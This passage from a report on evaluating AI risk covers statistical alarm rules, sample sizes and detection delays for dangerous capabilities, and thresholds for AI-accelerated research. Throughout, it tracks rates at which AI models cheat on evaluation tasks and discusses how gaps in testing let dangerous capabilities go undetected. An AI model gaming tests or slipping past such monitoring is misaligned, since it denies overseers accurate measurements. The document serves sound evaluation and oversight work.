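For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, although the data to apply it don't exist yet. Experts would estimate, with intervals, how much an AI model raises an attacker's chance of success, and simulations would combine their estimates. The alarm would go off if the 90th percentile of the simulated increases exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling. A 10% probability of exceeding the level would therefore be enough, which makes sense if a missed problem is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

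Comparing a single best estimate with the limit ignores these consequences. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores for written protocols by a factor of 1.97, just under the preset threshold of 2. Anterola and colleagues criticise the lack of a confidence interval. If the standard error was 15%, there was about a 46% chance that the true factor exceeded 2. An estimate just below a threshold is therefore hardly any evidence that the true value is below it.

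### What detection costs

An alarm is of little use if the tests are too small to trigger it. To compare two models with true rates p₁ and p₂, an evaluator needs about this many independent trials of each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two common standards. The test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time when none exists (counting errors in both directions), and should detect the real difference 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. Detecting that a rate has doubled takes:

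| Rates to distinguish | Trials of each model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

As models become safer, it takes more tasks to find out whether one has become twice as dangerous. If the tasks are related, the number needed is higher still. With the design effect of 2.2 from the earlier example, distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 5,100 tasks.

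X's tests of 100 tasks fall well short of this standard. If A's rate really fell from 12% to 5%, two such tests would detect the fall only about 43% of the time. A result that isn't statistically significant is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed. Evaluators can save some trials by giving both models the same tasks.

### Cumulative-sum alarms

A cumulative-sum alarm combines evidence from several tests, so it can detect a rise in cheating that may be too small to stand out in any one of them. After each test, the analyst subtracts a reference value from the number of cheats and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative.

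Suppose a developer's normal rate is 5%, every test has 100 tasks, the reference value is 7, and the alarm goes off when the running total reaches 6. Five tests find 8, 9, 6, 9 and 10 cheats. The running total after each test is 1, 3, 2, 4 and then 7, which triggers the alarm. A simpler rule that triggered an alarm only at 12 cheats in a single test would have missed the rise.

Both rules give a false alarm about once in 230 tests if the rate stays at 5%, so comparing their speed is fair:

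| New true rate | Average wait, cumulative sum | Average wait, 12 cheats in one test |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | about 6 tests | about 10 tests |
| 10% | 2.6 tests | 3.4 tests |

The advantage is largest for small changes. But six tests take half a year if the evaluator tests monthly, and three years if it tests twice a year. No alarm rule can make up for such infrequent testing. Lowering the alarm level would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

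### Watching many indicators

A tracker that follows four indicators for ten developers has 40 series. If nothing has changed and each series has a 5% chance of a false alarm in every round of tests, each round will produce two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 87% if the series are independent. Someone who publishes only the most alarming series will therefore usually have a false alarm to publish.

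Dividing the 5% threshold by 40 brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect. Distinguishing 10% from 20% would then take about 415 trials of each model instead of 200.

It's often better to treat the first alarm as a reason to test again on new tasks. If the second test also has a 5% false-alarm rate, the 40 series produce only 0.1 confirmed false alarms per round on average. But two tests with 80% power each confirm a real change only 64% of the time. For severe risks, the developer should therefore take inexpensive precautions after the first alarm, without waiting for the second test.

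Alarms for many developers at once may come from a run effect, so the evaluator should first check whether its own test or judge has changed.

### How late would a warning be?

A dangerous capability can exist for some time before any test finds it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a theoretical model of this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. In the model, an AI system's danger is placed on a single scale from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per step of AI progress. Evaluators have tests for different levels, and each level has a detection rate that describes how thoroughly it is tested. The evaluators' estimate of danger is the highest level any test has detected. Because the model assumes tests never give false positives, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

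Suppose the level that should trigger action is 5. The chance that evaluators still haven't noticed the crossing when danger reaches level 10 is:

chance of missing = e^(−sum of the detection rates for levels 5 to 10)

With a constant detection rate of 0.5 per level, this is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. The first two rows of the table below compare thorough and thin testing at every level. In the other two rows, evaluators have hardly any tests above level 6. Bova and colleagues emphasise that the numbers are illustrative.

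| Testing | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough at every level | almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Thin at every level | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Thorough up to level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Thin up to level 6 | 40% | 1.27 steps |

In the last row, the average delay is shorter than with thin testing at every level, even though the testing is worse. The average includes only detected crossings, and late ones now tend to go unnoticed altogether. Judging a warning system by how quickly it gave its past warnings can be misleading for the same reason.

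Bova and colleagues also simulate how to divide a testing budget. If evaluators run all their tests slightly above the current level, their estimates fall further and further behind. If they run them all near the trigger level, they don't see systems approaching it and have no time to prepare. Evaluators should therefore test at both levels. Before testing near the trigger level, they should also write down which results they would expect if their current estimates were right, and which if the estimates were too low.

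The steps in the model don't correspond to months, and Bova and colleagues could not work out realistic detection rates from published evaluations. They say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. For example, real tests give false positives, and dangers don't lie on a single scale. The model is more useful for showing where gaps in testing do the most damage than for predicting a delay.

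A simple case gives a rough estimate of the delay before the public learns of a new capability. Suppose an evaluator tests every six months and publishes two months later. A capability that appears at a random time waits an average of three months for the next test, so the public learns of it after an average of five months. If each test has only a 50% chance of detecting the capability, the average delay rises to 11 months.

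### When has progress broken its trend?

Some thresholds concern the speed of change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, but word them differently. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, under which a model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

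The fivefold rate and the three-month period come from the companies' policies. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is double the usual rate, which Anterola and colleagues apply over a year. Three months at five times the usual rate and a year at double the rate both produce one extra year's worth of progress. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit.

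To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues use scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They divide a company's gain between two of its leading models, released at least three months apart, by the time between the releases, then compare this rate with the company's earlier trend:

speed ratio = (gain in score / time between releases) / baseline rate

For Claude Mythos Preview, they used Anthropic's version of the index. The model scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is an increase of about 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from two models released about a year apart in 2024 and 2025, is about 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175.

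Anterola and colleagues give no interval for the ratio. If each of the four scores behind it had a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 4.3. The conclusion would still hold with that much measurement error, but it would have been doubtful if the threshold had been 3 or 4.

They keep the baseline period fixed because a moving one can hide a steady acceleration. If the speed of progress doubles every year, the ratio of each year's speed to the previous year's is always 2 and never reaches 5, even when progress is 32 times as fast as five years earlier. The ratio to a fixed starting year passes 5 in the third year. Cheating rates need a fixed baseline for the same reason. If each new model cheats 20% more often than its predecessor, no single step looks serious, but after six releases a rate of 5% has become 15%.

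Anterola and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the rule. It is backward-looking, because the gain measured in a new model happened before that model could help with research. A company could delay a release to keep the measured rate low. A faster trend also doesn't prove that AI caused it, since more computing power could have the same effect. They argue that such fast progress would justify extra precautions whatever its cause. That is reasonable, because defences against misuse would have less time to adapt.

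### What a published estimate should state

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend that pollsters measure and report the gap between their theoretical and actual errors, instead of merely warning that other errors exist. Safety trackers can't measure that gap yet, so they should at least publish the assumptions that an outsider would need in order to challenge an estimate. For developer A, a complete statement could look like this:

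| What to state | Entry for developer A |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of tasks on which A's current model cheats in X's test, in test conditions |
| Data | Five readings from months 0 to 17, with counts of 12/100, 10/50, 8/100, 6/50 and 5/100; three from X and two from Y |
| Assumptions | Random walk with a monthly variance of 0.01; Y reads 0.75 log-odds above X; independent tasks; no judge errors; no selective reporting |
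| Estimate and interval | 7.0%, with a 95% interval from 4.3% to 11.1% |
| Probability of exceeding 10% | 7% |
| Alternative models | A straight line gives 5.2%; a monthly variance of 0.001 gives 8.4% |
| Checks | Predicted the last reading correctly, but underestimates sudden improvements in simulations |
| What would change the conclusion | If X's next test, in month 20, finds at least 14 cheats in 100 tasks, a rate above 10% becomes more likely than not |
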